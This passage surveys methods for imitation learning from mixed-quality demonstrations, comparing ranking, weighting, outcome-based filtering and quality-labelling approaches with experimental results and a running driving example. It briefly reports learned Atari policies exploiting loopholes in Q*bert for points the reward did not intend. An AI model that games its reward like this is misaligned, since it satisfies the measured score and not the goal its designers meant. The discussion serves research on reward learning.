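T-REX doesn't remove bad demonstrations. It needs them for contrast, and the policy can end up better than any of the demonstrators.

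A ranking also excludes some of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate accounts. A reward function that is zero everywhere cannot explain why one trip ranked above another, and a sign-reversed one gets every comparison wrong. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the remaining set of reward functions, so ten comparisons leave about a thousandth of the original set. Truly random comparisons are not available in practice, as they note, and a ranking of twelve similar trips would rule out much less.

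For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from twelve recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by true score. Its policy beat the best recording in seven games, counting the best of three training runs. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones, and the policy still lost on average.

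The learned reward can also be inaccurate even when the policy scores highly. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward matched the true score poorly. Pan and colleagues also warn that using estimated quality as a reward, as their own method LEOS-IL does, may lead a policy to concentrate on the few highest-scoring actions instead of reproducing good behaviour as a whole.

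Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with imperfect rankings. On a hopping robot, it tolerated random swaps until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In a more realistic test, crowd workers watched pairs of Atari recordings and chose the better one, with six answers per pair. The most common answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

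### Making rankings out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum's method, D-REX, doesn't use human rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, and ranks the results from least to most noisy. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes them steadily worse.

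With one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games, its policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the policy averaged −9.5 and the demonstrations 3.7. (In Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.)

D-REX's assumption that noise makes behaviour worse fails when demonstrators competently pursue a bad aim. In robomimic, one operator deliberately threw the can out of the robot's workspace. Adding noise to a policy cloned from those throws would improve it, because it would miss the can more often, but D-REX would rank the throws with the least noise highest.

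Even a correct ranking can produce a bad reward function. Suppose a clone of the motorway speeders drives at 120 km/h where the limit is 100, and the random actions are speeds between 0 and 160. The average speed is then 120 without noise, 100 with half the actions random and 80 with all of them random. The ranking places less noisy driving higher, which is right because erratic driving is worse than steady speeding. But a reward that rises with speed also fits this ranking, and a policy that maximised it would drive at 160.

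Another problem is that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, as Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. With three levels, its training puts the middle level's total reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether that level has 1% noise or 50%. Their method, SSRR, fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between noise and performance. On three simulated robots, its policies improved on the demonstrations by 141–192%, compared with 39–89% for D-REX. The comparison of the learned rewards is less clear, because the paper gives two very different correlations between D-REX's reward and the true reward on the hopping robot, 0.797 and −0.023.

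SSRR gets its curve from an initial reward estimate inferred from the same demonstrations. It can correct assumptions about how much noise worsens performance, but it has no independent evidence that the demonstrators were pursuing the right goal. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) continues this work by looking for more systematic ways to worsen performance than adding noise.

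### Learning from a small trusted set

If an instructor vouches for a few drivers, their recordings form a trusted set and the rest form a mixed set. The company can then use positive-unlabelled learning to train a classifier that picks out the mixed clips that look trusted. This method treats the mixed clips as unlabelled, with an unknown blend of good and bad. Training an ordinary classifier to separate the two sets would label every mixed clip as bad, including those from good drivers.

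Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply this to behaviour cloning in a method called DWBC. If a share η of the mixed set is good, the average loss on its bad part is the average over the whole set minus the part due to good clips, which the trusted set can estimate. The classifier's output d, between 0 and 1, therefore minimises

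η · E_T[−log d] + E_M[−log(1 − d)] − η · E_T[−log(1 − d)]

where E_T is an average over the trusted set and E_M an average over the mixed set. For behaviour that makes up a share p_T of the trusted set and p_M of the mixed set, the best output is d = η · p_T / p_M.

For example, suppose half the mixed clips are good and one considerate manoeuvre makes up 10% of the trusted clips and 5% of the mixed ones. Good drivers then account for all the mixed clips that show the manoeuvre, and the formula gives d = 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 1. An ordinary classifier would give 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.67. For a cut-in that makes up 1% of the trusted clips and 10% of the mixed ones, the formula gives d = 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.05.

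DWBC then clones the mixed clips, weighting each by 1/(1 − d), with d limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore range from about 1.1 to 10, so bad clips keep some influence. If bad clips make up 90% of the mixed set, they still have half of its total weight, even with a perfect classifier. Trusted clips get a separate weight, which the engineer can adjust.

DWBC scored highest in about three-quarters of 36 tests on simulated robots and robot hands. In one test, the trusted set was a single expert recording of the hopping robot, and the mixed set contained nine more expert recordings among 1,000 recordings of random behaviour. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert, DWBC scored 86.7. Cloning the trusted recording alone scored 24.2, and cloning the mixed set scored 2.3.

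DWBC had a smaller advantage when the mixed data came from policies of many different skill levels. It came first in only five of those twelve tests, and plain cloning of the mixed set sometimes did better. Xu and colleagues chose the trusted recordings in these tests by their true reward, so the outside judgement contained no errors.

### Good behaviour that looks different

Weighting by likeness to trusted drivers can penalise good driving of another kind. If every trusted driver merges early, a considerate late merge looks untrustworthy. Fan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*, add that even mediocre behaviour is worth copying while the learner is worse. They propose weighting by advantage, which for policy π is

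A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the policy's expected total reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it takes action a first. Suppose taking a certain gap is worth 8 points. When the learner is a beginner with an expected reward of 5, the action's advantage is 8 − 5 = 3, so its weight should be positive. Once the learner's expected reward reaches 9, the advantage is 8 − 9 = −1 and the weight should be zero.

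Computing an advantage normally requires rewards, which imitation learning lacks. ILMAR instead trains a classifier to judge which of two actions is better. For the training comparisons, it assumes that the expert's actions are better than the learner's, and that both the demonstrators' and the learner's actions are better than random ones. ILMAR copies a demonstrated action only if the classifier gives it more than a 50% chance of being better than the learner's own. A second mechanism adjusts the classifier so that each training step brings the learner's policy closer to the trusted expert's actions. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) had already used a similar two-level scheme, which set confidence scores using a separate measure of the policy's quality.

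Fan and colleagues used one trusted recording and a mixed set of 400 expert recordings plus others from four half-trained policies. The table gives scores averaged over four simulated robots, again scaled so that random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 100.

| Expert share of the mixed set | Plain cloning | DWBC | Best other method | ILMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.4 | 65.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
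| 50% | 89.3 | 67.5 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 20% | 71.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 |

DWBC did worse than plain cloning in the first two conditions, mainly because it scored very low on a humanoid and a two-legged walker. On the other two robots, it beat ILMAR when only 20% of the mixed set was expert data. Its 2022 results therefore don't carry over reliably to new tasks, and an engineer should compare it with plain cloning before relying on it.

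ILMAR reduces the dependence on likeness but does not remove it. Its score in the hardest condition fell from 93.2 to 87.8 without the second mechanism, which pulls the policy towards the trusted recording. The other comparisons assume, much as D-REX does, that any demonstrator beats random behaviour, and an aggressive driver easily does. The classifier never learns from a direct comparison between a trusted action and a mixed one, because the dataset rarely contains both for the same situation.

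Demonstrators can also look different because they have different equipment. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration for feasibility as well as quality. A simulated copy of the learner tries to follow the demonstrated path, and the feasibility score falls as the copy strays from it. If the learner is a lorry, a motorcycle's route would get a low feasibility score, however well the motorcyclist rode. They also warn against comparing total rewards from different starting points. A driver who starts one street from the destination will get a higher total than one who starts across town, although the second may have driven just as well and shows the learner how to begin from there. Their method still needs someone to supply the total reward for each demonstration.

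### Methods that ask for no labels

Some methods weight demonstrations without scores, rankings or a trusted set. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, say that theirs, weighted GAIL, works without "extensive prior information". As *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) gives the formula, the weight of an action is

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1) · π(a | s)]^(1/(β + 1))

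where π is the learner's policy, β is a setting, and D is the probability, according to GAIL's classifier, that the action came from the learner and not from a demonstrator.

If the classifier is perfect, 1/D − 1 is the action's frequency in the demonstrations divided by its frequency in the learner's behaviour. Multiplying by π cancels the learner's preference among actions. If the demonstrators and the learner reach the situation equally often, the product is how often the demonstrators choose that action there. The formula therefore treats common actions as good ones, which is reasonable if people choose better actions more often.

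In the motorway example, with β at 1, the first weights would be √0.95 = 0.97 for the speeding majority and √0.05 = 0.22 for the careful drivers, so the careful share of the weighted data would fall from 5% to about 1%. Behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations, an older scheme that Xu and colleagues tested, makes a similar assumption more directly by weighting each action by an earlier clone's probability of taking it. It did worse than plain cloning in most of their tests.

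Wang, Du and Xu (2023) object to human scoring in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, partly because annotators may disagree about what is good. Their method, UID, applies positive-unlabelled learning without a trusted set. It assumes that a share α of the demonstrations resembles what the learner currently does, subtracts that share, and trains the learner to imitate the rest. The learner starts out bad, so the subtracted share should at first be the bad demonstrations, and the target changes as the learner improves.

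Suppose α is 0.3 and two manoeuvres each make up 10% of the demonstrations. If the first also makes up 20% of the learner's behaviour, subtracting 0.3 × 20% leaves it with 4 of the remaining 70 percentage points, or about 6% of the target. If the learner never performs the second, it keeps all 10 points, or about 14% of the target. UID's information about quality comes from the choice of α and the assumption that bad demonstrators behave like beginners. That assumption fits the jerky and the hesitant drivers, but the aggressive driver's behaviour would stay in the target because beginners do not cut smoothly into narrow gaps.

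In tests from November 2026, Pan and colleagues trained weighted GAIL on data that was at least half bad. It beat ordinary GAIL in five of eight tests, but never reached half the reward of GAIL trained on only the good data. On the Ant robot with 10% good data, it scored 972, about two-thirds of ordinary GAIL's reward. They explain that the weights require a nearly perfect classifier early in training, when GAIL is often unstable.

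Besides LEOS-IL and its expert check, Pan and colleagues describe two methods that use limited human input. L2D uses a small number of quality labels to learn to recognise good demonstrations in different styles. PAIL learns a reward from human comparisons, uses it to weight demonstrations, and adds the learner's own best attempts to the data.

### Who judges, and how far a mistake spreads

Most of these experiments took their judgements from the true reward, which imitation learning is supposed to lack. T-REX ranked its main demonstrations by their true score, and DWBC used the true reward to pick its trusted set. ILMAR's expert had learned from the true reward. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* used the demonstrators' normalised rewards as the confidence scores it needed to test 2IWIL. The results show how well the methods extend accurate judgements, but apart from the Atari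 comparisons by crowd workers, they provide little evidence of what happens with a fallible person's judgements.

Semi-verified learning and LEOS-IL use trusted judgements only to choose between answers they have already computed, so one mistake matters only if it changes the choice. DWBC uses the trusted set to define good behaviour, so a mistake in it can affect every similar clip.

Suppose the company has 10,000 mixed clips, of which half are good, 5% are cut-ins and the rest are bad in other ways. With ten trusted clips that are all good and an ideal classifier, DWBC's weights reduce cut-ins from 5% of the mixed data to 1% of the weighted data. If one of the ten trusted clips instead contains a cut-in that the instructor missed, cut-ins make up 10% of the trusted set, and the formula gives them d = 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 1. After the cap at 0.9, all 500 cut-ins get the highest weight, 10,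 and make up 8% of the weighted data, which is worse than the 5% the company would have had without weights. A real classifier might not generalise so confidently from one clip, but the method does depend on the classifier generalising from a few.

A larger trusted set protects against an isolated slip. If only one clip in 100 contains a cut-in, d is 0.1 and the cut-ins stay at the lowest weight. But a larger set doesn't help if the instructor sees nothing wrong with cutting in. That instructor would approve both the good clips and the cut-ins, so cut-ins would make up about 9% of the trusted set whatever its size, and each would again get a weight of about 10.

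## Judging demonstrations by their results

A company can judge a demonstration by what happens when a policy learns from it, rather than by asking someone whether it looks good. The driving company could train a policy, send it on trial drives (called rollouts), note which ones succeed, and keep the recordings that made success more likely. This requires a test that distinguishes successful trips from failed ones, which is much easier to write than a description of good driving.

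The test can also distinguish between demonstrations that all look successful. Two of the main studies of the approach used only demonstrations that had completed the task, so checking each one for success would have removed none.

### Learning a filter from trial runs

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, introduced a filter called Demo-SCORE, which works as follows:

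1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save copies of it at several stages of training.
2. Run each copy many times and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For every copy except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position at a single moment whether the rollout succeeded.
4. Keep the classifier that best predicts the results of the last copy's rollouts.
5. Average its predictions over each demonstration, and drop the demonstration if the result is below the average for the rollouts that the classifier learned from.

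In a simulated Square task, the researchers mixed demonstrations from a skilled operator with scripted ones that gripped the nut differently. Averaged over six mixtures, filtering with Demo-SCORE raised the policy's success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the successful rollouts to the training data without filtering gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. On four tasks with real robot arms, it raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points on average, with 30 trials of each policy.

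The demonstrations the method dropped were not bad in the ordinary sense. In one task, it tended to remove demonstrations in which the operator approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side. Operators had succeeded that way, but policies that copied them often failed. An outcome test measures how useful a demonstration is to a particular learner, so it might also remove a skilled driver's demonstrations if the learner cannot reproduce the manoeuvres.

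Demo-SCORE looks for positions that are common in failed rollouts, but these may not have caused the failure. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a task in which a robot must take a book off a shelf, pulling it horizontally if it stands alone and vertically if another book lies on top. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 showed a lone book against a white background, 20 a stacked book against white, and 40 a stacked book against a dark background. The policy learned to associate white with the horizontal pull. In tests against a white background, it often pulled a stacked book horizontally, making the upper one fall, and succeeded in only 44% of trials.

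The failed rollouts contained a stacked book, so Demo-SCORE apparently linked the stack to failure. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would make the problem worse, because those demonstrations show the robot what to do in that situation. The large number of horizontal pulls against white caused the failures.

### What would change without one demonstration

The direct way to measure a demonstration's effect is to retrain the policy without it and compare the results. With 300 demonstrations, that means training 300 more policies. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to estimate the effect without retraining.

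Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When z gets a very small extra weight ε, the best parameters θ shift slightly towards fitting it, by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) per unit of weight. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so its negative points towards a better fit. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the dataset, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

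If f is some measure of the policy's performance, it changes at the rate

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is this influence multiplied by −1/n.

For example, suppose nine drivers travel at 50 km/h and one at 70, and the policy has a single parameter, its speed. Training on squared error sets it to the average, 52. With L equal to half the squared error, H is 1, and adding weight to the fast driver raises the speed by 70 − 52 = 18 km/h per unit of weight. The estimated effect of removing that driver is −18/10 = −1.8 km/h, giving a speed of 50.2. Retraining without the driver would give 50, and the estimate differs slightly because the method treats the removal of a whole driver as a tiny change.

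The calculation shows that the clone would slow down, but whether that is an improvement depends only on f. The fast driver does harm if f is the share of trips without speeding, but may help if f is the share that arrive within 20 minutes.

### Tracing successes and failures

CUPID takes f to be the policy's expected return, where a rollout's return R is 1 if it completes the task and −1 if it fails. Computing the gradient of this directly would require a formula for how the world responds to each action. CUPID instead uses a standard result from reinforcement learning, which replaces the missing formula with an average over actual rollouts:

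influence of a demonstration = average over rollouts of R × (its effect on the log-probability of the rollout's actions)

A demonstration's influence is higher if it makes successful rollouts more likely and lower if it makes failed ones more likely. (The full formula also adjusts for length.) Suppose three trial drives succeed and one fails. If extra weight on a demonstration would raise the log-probability of each successful drive by 0.2 and that of the failed one by 1.0, its influence is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/4 = −0.1, so removing it should help.

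In the bookshelf task, CUPID traced the failures to horizontal pulls against a white background. Removing such demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%. In another task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations, and picked it up and repositioned it first in 40. For the tests, the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs both successes and failures, but CUPID could work from failures alone, and its policies succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

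Agia and colleagues used 25 rollouts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. On the robomimic datasets, the rankings stabilised after 25 to 50 rollouts on the simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport. Calculating the influences took about as much computation as training the policy.

The calculation is also approximate. Influence functions assume that training has reached a well-behaved minimum, which may not be true for large neural networks, and H is too large to use directly. CUPID compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers and replaces the training loss with a related quantity that worked better in practice. But CUPID only has to rank harmful demonstrations below helpful ones, which requires less accuracy than estimating the size of each demonstration's effect.

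CUPID's selections did not always match the robomimic operator labels. A rival method that uses no rollouts kept more demonstrations from the better operators, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, even one from the worst operators. On Lift, where the robot only has to pick up a block, about 15% of the data was enough. CUPID does not determine how many demonstrations to remove, so an engineer still has to train policies on datasets of different sizes to find out.

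CUPID also scores each demonstration as if the others did not matter. Suppose two demonstrations make one successful rollout more likely, and a third supports a different success by the same amount. All three get the same score, even though the third supports a success that the other two do not. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses demonstrations one at a time, with a bonus for effects that the chosen ones lack. With half the demonstrations on Square removed, its policy's success rate was 14.2 points higher than with CUPID.

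They also tested both methods on three real tasks, combining 10 successful real-robot rollouts with 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. Success averaged 85.8% with their method, 73.3% with CUPID, and 25.8% with either 600 demonstrations chosen at random or all 1,200. Each average comes from 120 trials, 40 per task. Their method's lead over CUPID is less certain than the lead both methods have over random selection. It was 20 points on one task but only 10 and 7.5 points on the other two.

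### Using a few chosen demonstrations as the test

Quality over Quantity, or QoQ, uses influence functions without necessarily running the policy. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, measure how much each training demonstration helps the policy predict the actions in 10 to 20 validation demonstrations, which represent the desired behaviour. For a recorded action a in situation s, the score is

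score(s, a) = max over validation actions (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1. A high score means that learning the training action would also make some validation action more likely. The formula leaves out H to save computing. QoQ averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Scoring each training clip by its maximum similarity to any validation action, instead of its average, stops irrelevant comparisons from lowering the score. If a clip of a grasp has a similarity of 0.9 to one validation action and 0 to nine others, its average is 0.09 but its maximum is 0.9. Averaging the scores over whole demonstrations keeps the filter from choosing hundreds of grasps and no reaching movements.

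Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on robomimic data in which the demonstrator deliberately throws the can away in half the demonstrations. With ten successful demonstrations for validation, 99.4% of the data QoQ selected came from successful demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best rival. BED, which had no examples of the goal, missed many deliberate throws of this kind. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, QoQ's policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials and the best rival in 56.7%. In both tests, the researchers gave the filters the number of successful demonstrations to look for.

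The method still requires gradients for every training action, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Using only the part of the network that produces actions reduced the compute needed, and on the banana task it was as accurate as using the whole network.

QoQ can also use rollouts as its validation set. For a cabinet-opening task, the researchers ran a policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration against the successes and against the failures, then subtracted the second score from the first. Training on the data filtered this way produced a better policy than training on the full dataset. When QoQ doesn't use rollouts, its validation set is a trusted set of demonstrations, and the people who choose them decide what counts as good behaviour.

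### How a time limit makes demonstrators look worse

Someone has to choose the details of an outcome test, even though it can seem objective because a computer can apply it. Guo and colleagues measured how much one detail, the time limit, matters, using the demonstrations from robomimic's two Better and two Worse operators. They trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, varying the number of demonstrations and the share from Worse operators. They ran each policy from 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could apply different time limits to the same rollouts.

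Each result is a data multiple, which is the number of demonstrations a dataset needs to match the success rate of an all-Better dataset, divided by the number in the all-Better dataset.

| Time limit | Square, all Worse | Square, half and half | Can, all Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

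Under robomimic's usual 25-second limit, about 62 Worse demonstrations are needed to match 40 Better ones on Square. With a 100-second limit, about 44 are needed. On a logarithmic scale, the longer limit removes 75% of the gap between the numbers of Worse and Better demonstrations needed on Square, but only 24% on Can.

Policies trained on Worse demonstrations often succeed late. With 100 demonstrations on Square, their success rate rises from 35% within 25 seconds to 52% within 100 seconds. The rate for policies trained only on Better demonstrations rises from 55% to just 57%. Thirteen of the 100 Worse demonstrations also run past 25 seconds, so a 25-second limit would have failed some of the demonstrators being compared.

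Much of what looked like bad demonstrating on Square therefore depended on the choice of time limit, but that does not make the 100-second limit correct. Even with the longer limit, all-Worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of execution time, which would matter on a production line but perhaps not in a home. About half of their late successes also involved losing or repeating a grip. Whether a fumble followed by a recovery counts as success cannot be determined from the recordings, so someone has to decide. A 20-minute limit on the company's trial drives would count against hesitant drivers in the same way.

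### Why mixing operators costs extra

The half-and-half dataset shows that demonstrations do not have fixed values that simply add up. If a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a Better one, the average value in a half-and-half set is

0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82

so the set should need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better one. It actually needs 13% more than that, or about 1.37 times as many. To match 40 Better demonstrations, the prediction is 49 and the measured requirement is 55.

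This excess stays at 13–14% under every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, replacing half of a set of 100 Worse demonstrations with Better ones lowered the policies' success rate from 52% to 47%.

Worse demonstrations are longer and supply more of the training data, but this does not explain the excess. Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them with a sampling method that gave every demonstration equal weight. The excess was 14% with equal weights and 15% with the usual method. They suggest that operators who move at different speeds give the policy conflicting actions for the same situation, though they did not test this directly.

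Mixing demonstrations from different operators can make a policy less successful even when the operators are good. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one Better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on 40 from two Better operators combined. The effect also varied between pairs. One pairing of a Better and a Worse operator needed about 32% more demonstrations than predicted, and another needed about 21% fewer. A filter that gives each person a single quality score cannot represent these differences between pairs.

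Adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised success in all four comparisons, which ranged from 12 of each to 40 of each, so the results do not support throwing the Worse ones away. This is the relevant comparison if the company already has the recordings, because discarding the Worse ones would leave it with a smaller set of Better ones.

When recording new data, the time each demonstration takes also matters. A Worse demonstration on Square takes 1.93 times as long to record as a Better one. Under the 25-second limit, it takes 1.55 Worse demonstrations to match one Better demonstration, which requires 1.55 × 1.93, or about 3 times as much recording time. Worse operators are therefore cheaper only if they earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. With a 100-second limit, they are cheaper only if they earn less than 47% of it.

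These figures come from four operators and two simulated tasks. The researchers repeated the training many times, so the results are fairly precise for these operators, but repeating the training cannot show how well the results apply to other people.

### Success by unsafe or rude means

CUPID's return depends only on whether a rollout completed the task. Suppose the company counts a trial drive as successful if the car arrives within 20 minutes without a collision. Drives succeed 95% of the time when the clone cuts in, because it gets through traffic faster, and 85% of the time when it doesn't. If the clone cuts in on 20% of drives, its overall success rate is 87%. Removing the aggressive drivers' recordings would lower this to 85%, so a filter that accurately estimated the recordings' effect would keep them.

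The bookshelf experiment avoided a similar problem because its designers also tested for a side effect. The robot had to get the target book without making the one on top fall. If they had checked only whether the target book came off the shelf, the careless horizontal pulls would have counted as successes, and CUPID would have been more likely to keep the demonstrations that caused them.

The company could likewise have an instructor watch the trial drives and mark any with a cut-in as a failure. The clone's success rate would then be 68%, and removing the aggressive drivers would raise it to 85%. The instructor would judge perhaps 100 drives instead of thousands of hours of recordings, and the influence calculation would trace those judgements back to the drivers. This may be the most useful feature of outcome-based filtering for tasks that nobody can define, although it still depends on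 the instructor objecting to cutting in.

### Harms that the trials do not show

An outcome test can also miss harm that is rare or comes after the trial ends. If a policy causes a serious incident on 1% of drives, the chance of seeing none in 25 independent drives is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, and in 100 drives it is still 37%. CUPID cannot trace a failure that never occurs in its rollouts, and it may credit the demonstrations behind that failure for the successful drives. Rankings that stabilise after 50 rollouts are therefore evidence only about common failures.

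More drives would help with rare incidents but not with harms that appear later. A clone that brakes late on every trip may wear out the brakes over a year, and one that passes cyclists too closely may lead someone to give up cycling, even though each trip ends successfully. To count such harms, the company would have to follow them up or penalise an early sign, such as the distance left when passing, and choosing that sign requires a judgement about good driving.

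The results also depend on the trial conditions. In the recycling-bin task, sliding worked until the researchers changed the bin's weight. CUPID favoured lifting because its rollouts used the altered bin. Rollouts with the original bin would have provided little evidence that lifting was better.

### Tasks without an agreed test

For some tasks, people cannot agree, or can agree only in part, on what counts as success. In one Demo-SCORE experiment, a robot had to fill a cup with jellybeans and deliver it. The original policy never finished, so Chen and colleagues divided the task into five stages and scored each rollout by the share it completed. Filtering raised the average score from 27% to 49% and full success from 0% to 20%. The stages of comforting a patient are less obvious than those of filling a cup, and a score based on stages would favour whatever its designer thought to include.

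QoQ can handle such a task without a written test, because its validation demonstrations can show good manner as well as good results. If they came from considerate drivers, considerate merging would score higher even when it made the trip longer. But taking the maximum similarity makes QoQ sensitive to mistakes in the validation set. Suppose one of ten validation clips contains a cut-in that the instructor missed. A training clip of a similar cut-in might have a similarity of 0.9 to that clip and 0.1 to each of the others. An average would give it 0.18, but QoQ gives it 0.9, as if all ten clips showed cut-ins. Averaging over a whole demonstration reduces the effect of this mistake when the cut-in is a small part of a long drive, but it also makes the cut-in harder to detect when the validation set has no mistakes.

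## Removing, weighting, labelling or correcting demonstrations

The company can score every demonstration using an instructor's marks or the results of trial drives, but it must then decide how to use the scores. It can drop the low-scoring demonstrations or give them less weight. It can also keep every demonstration and either give the policy each score as an input or try to correct the faults.

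### Four uses of one score

Suppose three drivers travel the same open road, where the limit is 50 km/h. They drive at 50, 52 and 66 km/h, and an instructor scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The policy chooses only a speed v, and training minimises squared error. The table gives the loss for each way of using the scores and the speed that minimises it.

| Use of the scores | Training loss | Learned speed (km/h) |
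|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | (v − 50)² + (v − 52)² + (v − 66)² | 56 |
| Drop scores below 0.5 | (v − 50)² + (v − 52)² | 51 |
| Weight by score | 0.9(v − 50)² + 0.9(v − 52)² + 0.2(v − 66)² | 52.5 |
| Label as high or low | (v_high − 50)² + (v_high − 52)² + (v_low − 66)² | 51 for "high", 66 for "low" |
| Correct 66 to 50 | (v − 50)² + (v − 52)² + (v − 50)² | 50.7 |

With labels, the policy learns two speeds, and the engineer sets the label to high quality when using it. On this road, the result is the same as dropping the third driver. The two approaches differ when one network handles many situations, because the third driver's recording also contains information about roundabouts and how the car responds to steering. The network can use this information in its high-quality driving.

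Labels also make some scoring errors easier to undo. If the instructor had reversed the scale, the company could get good driving by asking the model for low quality. If the company had instead used those scores to remove drivers, it would have dropped the good ones and would have to train again.

Correcting an action takes more information than a score provides. An instructor who gives a score of 0.2 also has to specify that 50 is the right speed. Sometimes the action is fine and the instruction needs correcting instead. If the third driver was answering an emergency call, the company can change the instruction from "drive normally" to "answer an emergency call". The loss is then the same as for labelling, with the instruction in place of the quality label.

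### Asking for high quality

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) used labels to train a general-purpose robot model on good and poor demonstrations, failures and earlier models' attempts. Annotators scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the speed label came from the recording's length. In use, the model's instructions specify quality 5, no mistakes and a faster pace than most of the recordings.

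To test the labels, they ranked laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed. They then trained eight models, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the added demonstrations were worse, while more data could make the models without labels worse.

They also sometimes exaggerate a label's effect by moving the model's labelled prediction further away from its unlabelled one. In the example, the predicted speed is 51 km/h with the "high" label and 56 km/h with no label. If both predictions are bell curves of equal width, the weakest setting they used, 1.3, moves the speed to 51 + 1.3 × (51 − 56) = 44.5 km/h. Nobody drove that slowly, and the instructor never judged whether that speed would be better.

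A single quality label combines everything the annotator cared about. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) gives each recording separate labels for speed and for how high the robot lifts. Policies trained on these labels followed requests for both at once almost as closely as requests for one, though slow movements succeeded less often. If someone could score consideration, a company could label it separately from pace.

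*Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) leaves the label blank when it is unclear whether a robot's action was good. However, it labels every human demonstration as high quality, so it could not filter out an aggressive driver.

### Three robot models on the same data

Yan, Gong and colleagues (October 2026) compared labelling, filtering and weighting in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. Their benchmark, AXIS-Bench, has 5,000 demonstrations by crowd workers who steered simulated robot arms. The team trained three robot models on these, then fine-tuned each on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks and tested it 1,200 times.

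A demonstration's score was the share of moments at which the robot was making progress towards the goal. For labelling, the researchers divided the scores into five equal groups and added a tag, from "Quality: 1" to "Quality: 5", to the robot's instructions. The table compares labelling whole demonstrations with plain cloning. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

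| Model | Success, plain cloning | Success, labels | Relative gain | Relative gain, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1% | 4% ± 6 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 74% | 23% ± 45 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8% | 6% ± 5 |

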